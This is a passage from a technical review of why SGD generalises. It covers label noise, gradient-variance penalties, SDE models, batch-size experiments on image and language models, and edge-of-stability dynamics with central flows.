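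This is good evidence that label noise can move a network to a better fit, but the reason is less clear. Random label changes also penalise overconfident predictions, which alters the loss itself and could account for part of the gain.

Ordinary batches needn't have the same effect as label noise. The derivation for label noise relies on the noise covariance being proportional to the Hessian. For other kinds of noise, there may be no fixed penalty, and Damian and colleagues construct an example in which SGD cycles forever. But explicit label noise isn't always necessary. Blanc and colleagues observe that training with it is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset containing each input twice, with labels y + δ and y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so the gradients never vanish. They suggest that other hard-to-fit data might have a similar effect, but don't prove it.

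### Choosing among ways to compute the identity

Noisy labels can also determine how a network divides a computation between its layers. Arditi and colleagues trained linear networks to return their input unchanged. Each network computes M₂M₁x, where each matrix M is the identity plus a matrix of trainable weights. Every label is the input plus random noise. The best prediction is x itself, so any pair with M₂M₁ = I is optimal. The obvious solution sets all the trainable weights to zero, but there are infinitely many others.

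With one input and one output, this is the model abx with target 1. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached the curve ab = 1 and then drifted along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started. These are the points on the curve where the expected squared gradient is smallest. Arditi and colleagues drew a fresh batch for every update, so the drift comes from the scatter, as with label noise, not from shuffling.

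With more dimensions, the result depends on the noise. If the noise is equally strong in every output and has an average variance of 1, the penalty is proportional to

Σᵢ (sᵢ² + vᵢ/sᵢ²)

where sᵢ is a singular value of M₁ and vᵢ is the noise variance in the corresponding direction. The same formula holds when the noise strengths differ. Setting the derivative to zero gives sᵢ = vᵢ^(1/4), so a direction with 16 times the noise variance has twice the singular value. Networks with 16 inputs and outputs closely followed this law. With equal noise, the formula requires every singular value to be 1 but leaves M₁ free to be any rotation or reflection, and the trained networks did come close to such matrices.

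When the noise is unequal, the penalty also differs from a preference for flatness. The total curvature on this set of solutions is lowest when all the singular values are 1, whatever the noise. SGD instead reached unequal singular values, which reduce the gradient noise but increase the curvature. An explicit penalty on the squared weights moved the singular values closer to 1, but the theory predicts that no finite penalty can bring them exactly to 1 when the noise is unequal.

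The prediction is less reliable when the inputs are also correlated. Arditi and colleagues found discrepancies when the covariance matrices of the inputs and the noise did not commute, and they don't yet know when minimising the penalty correctly predicts where SGD ends up.

Changing the parametrisation gave a different solution for the same data and the same set of functions. When each of the two trainable weight matrices was written as a product PQ, and P and Q were trained instead, both products collapsed towards zero, even without an explicit penalty on the weights. The gradient for P contains Q as a factor, and the gradient for Q contains P. If all these factors are zero, every example's gradient is zero despite the noisy labels, and so is the implicit penalty. Networks whose weights were trained directly, starting from the same nonzero matrices, did not collapse.

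## Do small batches help because of their noise or because of their penalty?

The batch-gradient penalty may explain why networks trained with small batches often do better on new data. An older explanation is that noise, the random movement from batch to batch, might carry the parameters away from solutions that generalise badly. In both explanations the effect depends mainly on the ratio h/B, so most comparisons of batch sizes fit either one.

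### SGD as gradient flow with noise

Write a batch gradient as g + ξ/√B. Here g is the full gradient, and ξ is a random vector with mean zero and the same covariance matrix C as the gradients of single examples. One update then adds a random displacement with covariance h²C/B. A stretch of training time t contains t/h updates. If their displacements are independent, the covariances add up to t(h/B)C. Merging the steps into a continuous path gives a stochastic differential equation, which is gradient flow with random forcing:

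dθ = −∇L(θ)dt + √(h/B) · C(θ)^(1/2) dW

where W is Brownian motion. By analogy with physics, researchers call h/B the temperature. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) provides the mathematical basis for approximating SGD in this way when the learning rate is small.

Smith and colleagues raise two objections to using the equation to explain generalisation. First, with shuffling, the displacements aren't independent, because to first order in h they cancel over an epoch. Second, the equation becomes exact only as h goes to zero, and the temperature goes to zero in the same limit. SGD and the equation may therefore behave differently at any learning rate large enough to matter.

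Separating the two explanations requires changing the training procedure so that the noise and the penalty no longer rise and fall together. Four such changes lead to different predictions:

| Change to training | If only the noise matters | If only the penalty matters |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate, explicit batch-gradient penalty | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers |
| Several small steps on each batch instead of one large step | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls |
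| Full gradient plus noise with the same covariance as SGD's | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low |
| Full gradient plus explicit batch-gradient penalty | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers |

In the third row, the penalty account predicts no recovery because the variance part of the penalty comes from shuffling, not from independent noise.

### Changing the penalty while keeping the batches

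Smith and colleagues tried the first two changes on CIFAR-10. They trained a wide residual network for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32 and a constant learning rate h. On the ordinary loss, test accuracy peaked at h = 2⁻⁶, about 0.016. They then fixed the learning rate at 2⁻⁹, an eighth of that value, and added the batch-gradient penalty to the loss explicitly, with a coefficient λ in place of h. Test accuracy peaked at λ = 2⁻⁶. So the best penalty strength equalled the best learning rate, as the derivation suggests, even though the temperature in these runs was an eighth as high.

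Adding the penalty also removed much of the reason for using a large learning rate. Without the penalty, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. With λ = 2⁻⁶, both were 2⁻⁸. In another experiment, different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy when λ/B was the same, as they do in ordinary training when h/B is the same.

The match between the two optima is less precise than it looks. The reported settings are all powers of two, so the true optima could differ somewhat. Each accuracy is the average of the best five of seven runs, with each run scored by its highest test accuracy at any point. With h = 2⁻⁶ and batches of 32, mh is about 24, far outside the range where the derivation should be accurate. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty can replace a large learning rate in this network, but weaker evidence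 for the exact coefficient.

To weaken the penalty instead, Smith and colleagues used n-step SGD, which takes n steps of size h/n on one batch before moving to the next. To first order in h, these steps add up to one ordinary update and have the same noise. To second order, they move the parameters by

−hgₖ + (h²/2)(1 − 1/n)Hₖgₖ

where gₖ and Hₖ are the gradient and Hessian of the batch loss. An ordinary update has only the first term. The second term points towards larger values of ‖gₖ‖², and it cancels all but 1/n of the batch-gradient penalty.

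On CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16. Every version trained for 400 epochs, so the 16-step version made 16 times as many updates and still did worse. Accuracy also fell as n increased when Smith and colleagues fixed the number of updates, and when they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each n.

They conclude that temperature doesn't control the benefit of SGD in this setting. But the n-step version has the same noise as ordinary SGD only to first order. Suppose a batch loss has curvature c in some direction, with hc = 0.5. One ordinary update of step size h moves the parameter 50% of the way to that batch's minimum, while 16 steps of size h/16 move it about 40% of the way. The n-step version therefore also has less noise in sharp directions. The experiment shows that the simplest version of the noise account is incomplete,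 because second-order effects clearly matter, but it can't show that noise is irrelevant.

### Adding noise to the full gradient

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) tried the third change in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* and found strong evidence for noise. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, using the same learning-rate schedule for three methods. Full-batch gradient descent reached 75.5% test accuracy, and SGD with batches of 125 reached 89.4%. Full-batch gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, whose covariance they matched to that of the batch gradients throughout training, reached 89.3%.

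Noise can therefore produce the whole benefit in this setup without any shuffling, which contradicts the prediction of the penalty account. But the scatter of the parameters could still favour low gradient variance, as it does in training with label noise.

The kind of noise seems to matter. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) added simpler noise to a full-batch run that reached 75.42% accuracy without it. Additive noise lowered the accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%. However, these runs had far fewer updates than the one with matched noise, so the kind of noise isn't the only difference.

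Li and colleagues also tested whether the size of the individual steps matters once the noise is fixed. Their algorithm, SVAG, divides the learning rate by a number l and computes each gradient from two independent batches, with weights

(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2

The weights sum to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares sum to l, so the variance is l times as large. Over a given training time, SVAG takes l times as many steps as SGD, each with a smaller learning rate. It therefore has as much random movement as SGD, but its penalty on the full gradient is l times weaker. Li and colleagues prove that SVAG approaches the stochastic differential equation as l grows, with an error proportional to 1/l.

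With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, increasing l up to 32 left the accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10 about the same. This suggests that SGD doesn't need large individual steps to generalise well, provided the noise stays the same. With batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, SGD and SVAG followed different paths. Li and colleagues note that in such cases the accuracy of SGD declines while that of the differential equation stays high, so the finite steps are harmful there.

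*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects that two algorithms can share a differential equation and resemble each other even if that equation models neither of them well. The convergence theorem resolves this objection only for large l, because it doesn't give the size of the error at l = 32. But the objection is about the equation, so it doesn't affect the practical finding that smaller steps with amplified noise preserved the accuracy.

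### Full-batch training without the noise

If noise were necessary, no full-batch method could match SGD. Geiping and colleagues set out to find one that does. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly altered copies of the images and changed the full-batch procedure one step at a time:

| Procedure | Updates | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
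| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Penalty over blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Most of the original gap had little to do with regularisation. SGD and the first full-batch run both trained for 300 epochs, but SGD made 390 times as many updates. Longer training and clipping closed 91% of the gap. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, here 0.25, which reduces the damage from instability in full-batch training. With both changes, the full-batch training loss was similar to SGD's.

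The remaining gap is a better measure of what SGD adds beyond faster optimisation. At 93.85% accuracy, the network still had an error rate of 6.15%, compared with 4.30% for SGD. Adding the penalty and doubling the learning rate reduced the error to 4.46%, or 4.32% with the smaller blocks. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty left the error at 6.25%, so the penalty was essential to this improvement. Adding the same penalty to SGD reduced its error only from 4.30% to 4.19%, which is within the variation between runs, as we would expect if SGD already had most of the benefit.

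The full-batch method still uses batches to compute its penalty. Geiping and colleagues computed it over fixed blocks of images, so it depends on how much the gradients of small groups disagree, which a penalty on the full gradient alone would not capture. They also set its coefficient to h/4, where h is the full-batch learning rate. That rate peaked at 0.8, compared with 0.1 for SGD, so the penalty's nominal strength was up to eight times as high. The result shows that a deterministic penalty can replace batch noise, but not that SGD has a penalty of the same strength.

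The method also worked for other networks with almost no retuning. With blocks of 32, full-batch training did slightly better than SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, and about half a percentage point worse on VGG-16.

Geiping and colleagues also ran SGD with identical batches in the same order every epoch. It still reached 95.25%, so SGD doesn't need fresh random batches to generalise well. They attribute the small drop mainly to batch normalisation, which computes its averages over each batch. With group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch, the fixed order gave 94.44% and reshuffling gave 94.55%.

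Sampling with replacement gave 95.70%, the same as shuffling. This is a problem for the strict penalty account, which ties the variance term to shuffling. The effect of small batches in this network depends on neither reshuffling nor visiting every example exactly once.

These runs still had one source of randomness, the altered images. Without any alterations, SGD reached 84.32% with its standard settings and 90.07% after retuning, while full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 89.17%. Geiping and colleagues then created ten altered copies of every image in advance and kept them fixed. On this larger dataset, SGD reached 95.20%. Full-batch training reached 88.44% with only longer training, and 95.11% when clipping and the penalty were added. This last method used no randomness after the starting point, so high accuracy doesn't require noise during training.

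Some later work still treats slow optimisation as evidence that noise helps. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports 85.52% test accuracy for SGD with batches of 32 and 32.71% for full-batch training, and credits the difference to noise. But the full-batch network hadn't fitted its training data, so the comparison can't distinguish a preference among solutions that fit the data from a failure to reach one. The paper's comparison of batches of 32 and 2,048 is more informative, because the networks fitted their training data perfectly at both sizes. Their test accuracy differed by 2.25 percentage points.

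### Which gradients the penalty has to cover

*Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* tests the penalty on more datasets. Novack, Kaur and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and 5,120 images, then added different penalties to the large-batch runs. They computed each penalty over groups of 128 images within each large batch and tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method.

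One alternative, the Fisher penalty, computes the gradients using labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions instead of the true labels. Two others penalise the Jacobian, which describes how the network's outputs change with its parameters. The gradient of the loss is the Jacobian multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. That slope is small for examples the network already classifies correctly with confidence, so a gradient penalty gives them little weight. The Jacobian penalties instead weight the outputs equally or at random.

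| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Large batches | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| Large, batch-gradient penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| Large, Fisher penalty | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |
| Large, Jacobian penalty, equal weights | 90.41 | 65.95 | 22.86 | 91.76 |
| Large, Jacobian penalty, random weights | 90.46 | 66.41 | 26.07 | 92.08 |

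Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The batch-gradient penalty recovered most of the lost performance on all four datasets, and the Fisher penalty recovered all of it on three. The Jacobian penalties helped little or did harm. Making the outputs less sensitive to the parameters in general therefore isn't enough.

The size of the groups also matters. On CIFAR-100, computing the batch-gradient penalty over groups of 2,560 instead of 128 gave 64.23% accuracy, worse than large batches with no penalty. The larger groups make the variance part of the penalty 20 times smaller. A coefficient 20 times as large would restore it, but would also make the penalty on the full gradient 20 times as strong. The result fits the idea that disagreement between small groups is the important part of the penalty.

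The Fisher results complicate this explanation. With labels drawn from the network's own predictions, the average gradient is zero and only the variance should remain, so a larger coefficient ought to compensate for larger groups. On Tiny-ImageNet, the Fisher penalty kept most of its benefit with groups of 2,560, reaching 37.71% accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell to 65.44%. A noisier estimate of the penalty may be part of the reason, because a batch of 5,120 contains only two groups of 2,560, compared with 40 groups of 128.

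Novack and colleagues also tried to recover accuracy without any penalty. They kept the direction of the large-batch gradient and rescaled it to the length of a small-batch gradient. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 92.16%, close to the 92.33% of small batches. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 68.4%, compared with 71.21% for small batches and 66.17% for large ones in that set of runs. The difference between datasets limits what we can conclude from the other experiments in this section, because Smith, Li, Geiping and their colleagues all relied heavily on CIFAR-10.

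### Batches of a graph

Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, tried to remove the gradient-variance penalty while still dividing the data into batches. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as products in a network of purchases, using information from neighbouring nodes. The researchers split the nodes into random batches and ignored the connections between batches. They either updated the parameters after every batch or added up the batch gradients and made a single update. Adding up the gradients removes the penalty, but the connections between batches are still ignored.

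| Test accuracy (%) | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 72.04 | 78.89 | 80.08 |
| Random batches, gradients added up | 70.94 | 76.84 | 83.01 |
| Random batches, one update each | 77.70 | 82.60 | 83.15 |

With SGD, updating after every batch instead of adding up the gradients first raised accuracy by almost seven percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the variance penalty. But adding up the gradients also means fewer updates per epoch, and the experiments of Geiping and colleagues show how much that alone can lower accuracy. The results with Adam also raise doubts about the penalty explanation, because the difference between the two kinds of update almost disappears, even though batches still do better than the full graph. Most of the gain with Adam therefore comes from ignoring some of the graph's connections.

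Wang and colleagues also compare ways of choosing batches. At the random starting point, the gradient variance of their random batches was orders of magnitude lower than that of batches that preserve more of the graph's local structure. The researchers link this low variance to better accuracy, which differs from the usual argument for small batches, that more gradient noise helps.

### Training that sees each example once

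All these experiments repeat a limited training set many times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their examples only about once, so each batch is close to a fresh sample from the source of the data. For the expected loss on that source, this amounts to sampling with replacement, and the variance term disappears from the average path. There is also no fixed set of examples to overfit, so the usual reason for wanting a preference is weaker, though the scatter of the parameters could still produce one.

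In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared single-pass training with repeated passes over a small subset of the same data. They trained ResNet-18 on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text. ImageNet isn't large enough for single-pass training, so they imitated a single pass by training for ten epochs on altered images. With repeated data, large batches did better at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower test loss. In single-pass training, large batches stayed ahead throughout.

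The comparison is at equal numbers of updates, so the large-batch runs also saw more data, which could hide a modest benefit from noise. To test whether batch size leads training to a different kind of solution, Vyas and colleagues started training GPT-2-small with batches of 64 and switched to 512 partway through. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted in time. They did the same with the image classifier, switching from 32 to 512.

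They also compared the networks' predictions at equal loss. After the switch, a network differed from one trained only with large batches about as much as two large-batch networks from different random starts differed from each other. The early noise apparently had no lasting effect on the learned function, though this test could not detect differences smaller than those between random starts.

Vyas and colleagues conclude that in single-pass training the benefit of small batches is purely computational. A small batch gives a less accurate gradient but takes less computation, and it allows more updates for the same amount of data. They also found that an explicit penalty on the size of the weights can still help in single-pass training, so the lack of overfitting doesn't fully explain the result.

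Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, compared batch sizes on equal amounts of data and got the opposite ranking. They trained a 30-million-parameter language model on 600 million tokens (word fragments), with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. They tuned four optimisers separately for each batch size, and all four did best with the smallest batches. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, plain SGD with a batch size of 1 matched a standard configuration of AdamW, a version of Adam, with a batch size of 512, though they had not retuned the AdamW configuration for that model.

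The two rankings are compatible because one compares runs with the same number of updates, where large batches use more data, while the other compares runs on the same amount of data, where small batches make more updates. Marek and colleagues explain their result without implicit regularisation. They argue that large batches need larger steps to make the same progress, and that a gradient predicts the loss less accurately far from where it was computed.

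Some earlier reports that small batches work badly in language models came from incomplete tuning of β₂, which controls how slowly old gradients fade from Adam's average of squared gradients. Marek and colleagues recommend adjusting β₂ so that they fade over the same number of tokens at every batch size. Under this rule, a β₂ of 0.95 at a batch size of 512 becomes about 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. When they applied the rule to an earlier experiment in which small batches had done worse, the difference disappeared.

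In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through pretraining led to a higher loss than continuing with small batches. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of that gap over the next 8% of training, while keeping them in the same number of random directions barely helped. This suggests that small batches help mainly by making better progress in a few sharp directions. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) finds a difference between language models and image classifiers, and relates it to whether training repeats its data.

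Even so, batch size may affect properties of a language model that its pretraining loss doesn't measure. *Nexus* (2026) compares models with one and three billion parameters trained with batches of 128 and 256. At the same pretraining loss, the smaller batches gave somewhat better results on other tasks, mostly early in training. They also made training much slower, possibly because the experiment changed only the learning-rate schedule along with the batch size, the kind of incomplete tuning that Marek and colleagues describe. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) predicts that batch noise changes which Adam settings lead to flatter solutions. Its experiments support this both in single-pass pretraining and in training with repeated passes over the data.

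## What happens when the steps are too large for the small-step analysis?

The derivations of both penalties assume that each step changes the gradient only slightly. For the loss ½Sθ², the modified flow, which includes the gradient penalty, matched gradient descent closely at hS = 0.1 and 0.2. It fails when hS is larger, as the factors applied to θ over one step show:

| hS | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Modified flow |
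|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

At hS = 0.5, the penalty clearly improves the approximation. At hS = 1.9, gradient descent jumps over the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side, whereas the modified flow approaches the minimum smoothly and leaves only 2.5% of the distance. Gradient flow leaves 15%, so the correction makes the predicted speed of convergence less accurate. Above hS = 2, gradient descent diverges, while both flows still converge.

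Adding more correction terms doesn't help. The full series, for ln(1 − hS), no longer converges once hS reaches 1, and all its terms have the same sign, so each added term predicts an even faster approach to the minimum. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that on a quadratic loss with a minimum, the series always predicts a falling loss, however many terms we keep. A flow along a line can't get past the minimum anyway, because it would stop there, where the gradient is zero.

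### A flow through complex numbers

Rosca and colleagues get around this obstacle by letting the parameters take complex values. They replace the series with the function ln(1 − hS) itself, which is still defined when hS is above 1:

ln(1 − hS) = ln(hS − 1) + iπ

When hS = 1.9, the flow starts at θ, passes through about 0.95iθ halfway through the step, and ends at −0.9θ, so it goes around the minimum in the complex plane instead of through it. The real part of the flow's exponent over one step, ln(hS − 1), is negative when hS is below 2 and positive above, so the flow diverges exactly when gradient descent does.

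The flow is exact for quadratic losses, but for other losses it leaves out the terms with third and higher derivatives. In a small network, it followed gradient descent more closely than the other flows over a few steps. Over longer runs, its errors built up if the sharpness exceeded 2/h, probably because the flow's parameters need not return to real values after each step. Computing the flow also requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at every step, which is impractical for large networks.

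The missing terms matter because a quadratic model predicts that training diverges once the sharpness passes 2/h, but neural networks usually don't diverge. On a test function with two parameters, Rosca and colleagues found that the complex flow stopped following the path of gradient descent when the sharpness was far above 2/h. Adding back one third-derivative term was enough to recover the general path.

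### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of many networks during full-batch gradient descent. While the sharpness was below 2/h, it tended to rise, which they call progressive sharpening. It then hovered at or just above 2/h. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with step size h = 0.01, so 2/h was 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction. At first each swing was larger than the last, as the quadratic model predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training didn't diverge, and the loss went on falling.

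The learning rate limits the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with h = 2/200 until its sharpness settled at 200, then reduced h to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300.

Steps small enough to avoid the edge of stability can be impractical. For a VGG image classifier, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below 2/h throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. Training with h = 0.16, for which 2/h is 12.5, took 329 steps.

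With cross-entropy loss, however, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, when the predictions become confident. Sharpening is also weaker when the network is wider or shallower, or when the task is easier. Why sharpening happens is still unexplained.

In many but not all of these networks, gradient descent stayed close to gradient flow until the sharpness S reached 2/h. At that point hS/2 = 1, so the gradient penalty's correction in the sharpest direction is as large as the gradient itself.

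### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training doesn't diverge. Let θ̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the unit vector in the sharpest direction, and x the displacement along it. Expanding the loss to third order gives the gradient to second order:

∇L(θ̄ + xu) = ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ̄) + O(x³)

The term xSu drives the oscillation and changes sign with x. The next term arises because the curvature along u varies with position. It contains x², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so it doesn't cancel over successive steps. Each step therefore also moves the parameters by −(h/2)x²∇S, which lowers the sharpness.

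An example with three parameters makes this concrete:

L = ½(p + q)x² − 3p − q

When x = 0, the sharpness is p + q, and the loss falls as p and q rise, so progressive sharpening is built in. The loss has no minimum, so it can represent only a stretch of training. One step of gradient descent changes the parameters to

x(1 − h(p + q)),  p + h(3 − ½x²),  q + h(1 − ½x²)

If h = 0.1, then 2/h is 20. While x is small, p + q rises by about 0.4 per step. Once p + q passes 20, the swings in x grow. When x² exceeds 4, p + q starts to fall. It eventually drops below 20, the swings shrink, and the cycle begins again. p + q can also stay at exactly 20 while x alternates between 2 and −2.

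Damian and colleagues derive similar equations for general losses. In these equations, α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which gradient flow would raise the sharpness, β = ‖∇S‖², and the balance is at x² = 2α/β. In the example, α = 4 and β = 2. In their experiments with small image and text classifiers, the cycles died down and the oscillation settled close to the predicted size.

They conclude that gradient descent approximately follows a path that reduces L under the constraint

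S(θ) ≤ 2/h

The path can still move freely in most directions, which helps explain why training at the edge of stability is fast. The theorem covers a limited number of steps and a single unstable direction. It assumes progressive sharpening and certain conditions on the higher derivatives. Those conditions failed in some experiments, especially with the logistic loss, which required a more general version of the equations.

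Unlike a gradient penalty, this bias has no effect while the sharpness is below 2/h. It also prevents training from ending at some minima, which a gradient penalty does not do.

### The central flow

The cycles are hard to predict in detail, particularly with several unstable directions. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe only the average path. Over an oscillation, x averages to zero and x² averages to its variance, σ². Averaging the expansion above therefore gives

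dθ/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/h. By the chain rule, it changes under this flow at the rate

dS/dt = −∇S·∇L − ½σ²‖∇S‖²

Setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²

This is the same balance that Damian and colleagues found. Substituting it into the flow gives the central flow for one unstable direction:

dθ/dt = −(∇L − ((∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²)∇S)

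The subtracted term is the part of ∇L parallel to ∇S. The central flow is therefore a projection of gradient flow that keeps only the movement that leaves the sharpness unchanged. If the sharpness is below 2/h, or if gradient flow would lower it, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

In the example, gradient flow from x = 0 moves p and q with velocities 3 and 1. The projection changes these to 1 and −1, so p + q stays at 20. Gradient descent matches this projected motion exactly at the balance, raising p by 0.1 and lowering q by 0.1 at every step. The loss at the centre of the oscillation falls at a rate of 2 instead of 10, so the constraint slows training.

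The swings add ½ × 20 × 4 = 40 to the loss. In general they add about σ²/h, which varies during training, so the measured loss can rise while the loss at the centre falls. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises.

The strength of the sharpness penalty, ½σ², depends on how strongly training pushes the sharpness against its limit, so it is not simply proportional to the learning rate h. The learning rate sets that limit and how fast the parameters move.

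If several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix replaces σ². The same requirements determine it: no eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/h, and oscillations occur only in directions where the curvature has reached 2/h. In a test on a vision transformer trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with h = 0.01, one eigenvalue reached 2/h = 200 around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent throughout and predicted the variance of the oscillation in each direction.

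The central flow becomes less accurate at larger learning rates, after large spikes in the loss, and when higher derivatives matter. Spikes and higher derivatives caused more trouble with cross-entropy than with squared error. In one run, the sharpness under gradient descent settled noticeably below 2/h, so the central flow applied a penalty of the wrong strength. This error accumulates over a long run.

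### Other routes to the same flow

The averaging argument is informal and assumes that the sharpness stays at 2/h. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent in increasingly sharp valleys. Letting h alone go to zero would not work, because 2/h would rise above the sharpness and gradient descent would no longer be at the edge of stability. The derivation separates three time scales. The displacement changes sign at every step, its size and the sharpness cycle more slowly, and the centre drifts more slowly still.

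Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two successive points, which Litman had introduced earlier that year:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/2h

Setting the function's derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − h∇L(θ), one step of gradient descent. Doing the same for θ′ gives the step from θ′ back to θ. The function is therefore stationary only where gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two.

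Now write the two points as θ̄ + xu and θ̄ − xu. To second order in x, half of A is

L(θ̄) + ½x²(S(θ̄) − 2/h)

This is the standard Lagrangian for minimising L subject to S ≤ 2/h, with ½x² as the multiplier. Moving θ̄ downhill on this expression produces the force ½x²∇S. If x² adjusts to keep the sharpness within the limit, the result is the central flow.

If x instead changes gradually according to its own equation, the result is a version of rod flow, an earlier model by Regis and Chewi that tracks the midpoint of two successive points and the distance between them. Rod flow averages out only the changes of sign, so it still shows the cycles in sharpness, whereas the central flow averages out the cycles too. The two models describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail, although they had seemed to rest on different assumptions. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, also averages the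 gradient over two opposite points and obtains the same kind of third-derivative correction.

### How accurate is the gradient penalty?

Cohen, Damian and colleagues also tested the modified flow directly, by training a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and h = 0.01. They compared gradient descent with gradient flow, with and without the gradient penalty, by the loss, the squared gradient, the network's outputs on two examples and the distance between the parameters.

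While the sharpness was below 200, adding the penalty brought gradient flow slightly closer to gradient descent, but gradient flow was already a good approximation without it. Once the sharpness reached 200, gradient flow moved far from gradient descent with or without the penalty, while the central flow stayed close. Most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arose at the edge of stability, where the penalty doesn't describe it.

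The result fits Rosca's earlier measurements, in which the penalty only slightly improved the prediction for most single steps. It also fits the penalty's success in the model abx, where the sharpness was about 5.5 with h = 0.1, well below the limit of 20. The experiment measured the path of training, not test accuracy. It used plain gradient descent, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues say the penalty could matter more with momentum.

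They raise a further problem for experiments that add a gradient penalty explicitly. Suppose the added term is (τ/4)‖∇L‖². For the loss ½Sθ², one step then multiplies θ by 1 − hS − ½hτS², and training becomes unstable when S exceeds

(√(1 + 4τ/h) − 1)/τ

This limit is always below 2/h. With h = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, it falls from 200 to 78.08, and the sharpness of their network settled near 78. An explicit penalty therefore changes the limit on sharpness as well as the loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues suggest that this side effect could explain why explicit penalties improve test accuracy, including in the full-batch experiments of Geiping and colleagues. They expect that following the penalised flow accurately would bring no such improvement, but they haven't tested this.

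The results of Geiping and colleagues don't fit the suggestion easily. Doubling the learning rate halves the limit, 2/h, but it didn't reduce their error when they used no penalty. A penalty on the full gradient with τ = h lowers the limit by only a further 38%, yet adding their penalty closed most of the remaining gap to SGD. This may be because their penalty also covered disagreement between small groups of images. Gradient clipping also shortened some of the steps, so the actual limits in those runs are uncertain.

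### What limits SGD?

With SGD, the sharpness of the full loss usually settles below 2/h, and smaller batches make it settle lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose that training regulates a different quantity, which they call batch sharpness:

Σₖ gₖᵀHₖgₖ / Σₖ ‖gₖ‖²

Here gₖ and Hₖ are the gradient and Hessian of batch k. The ratio measures the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's own gradient. To second order, an update on batch k changes the loss on that batch by

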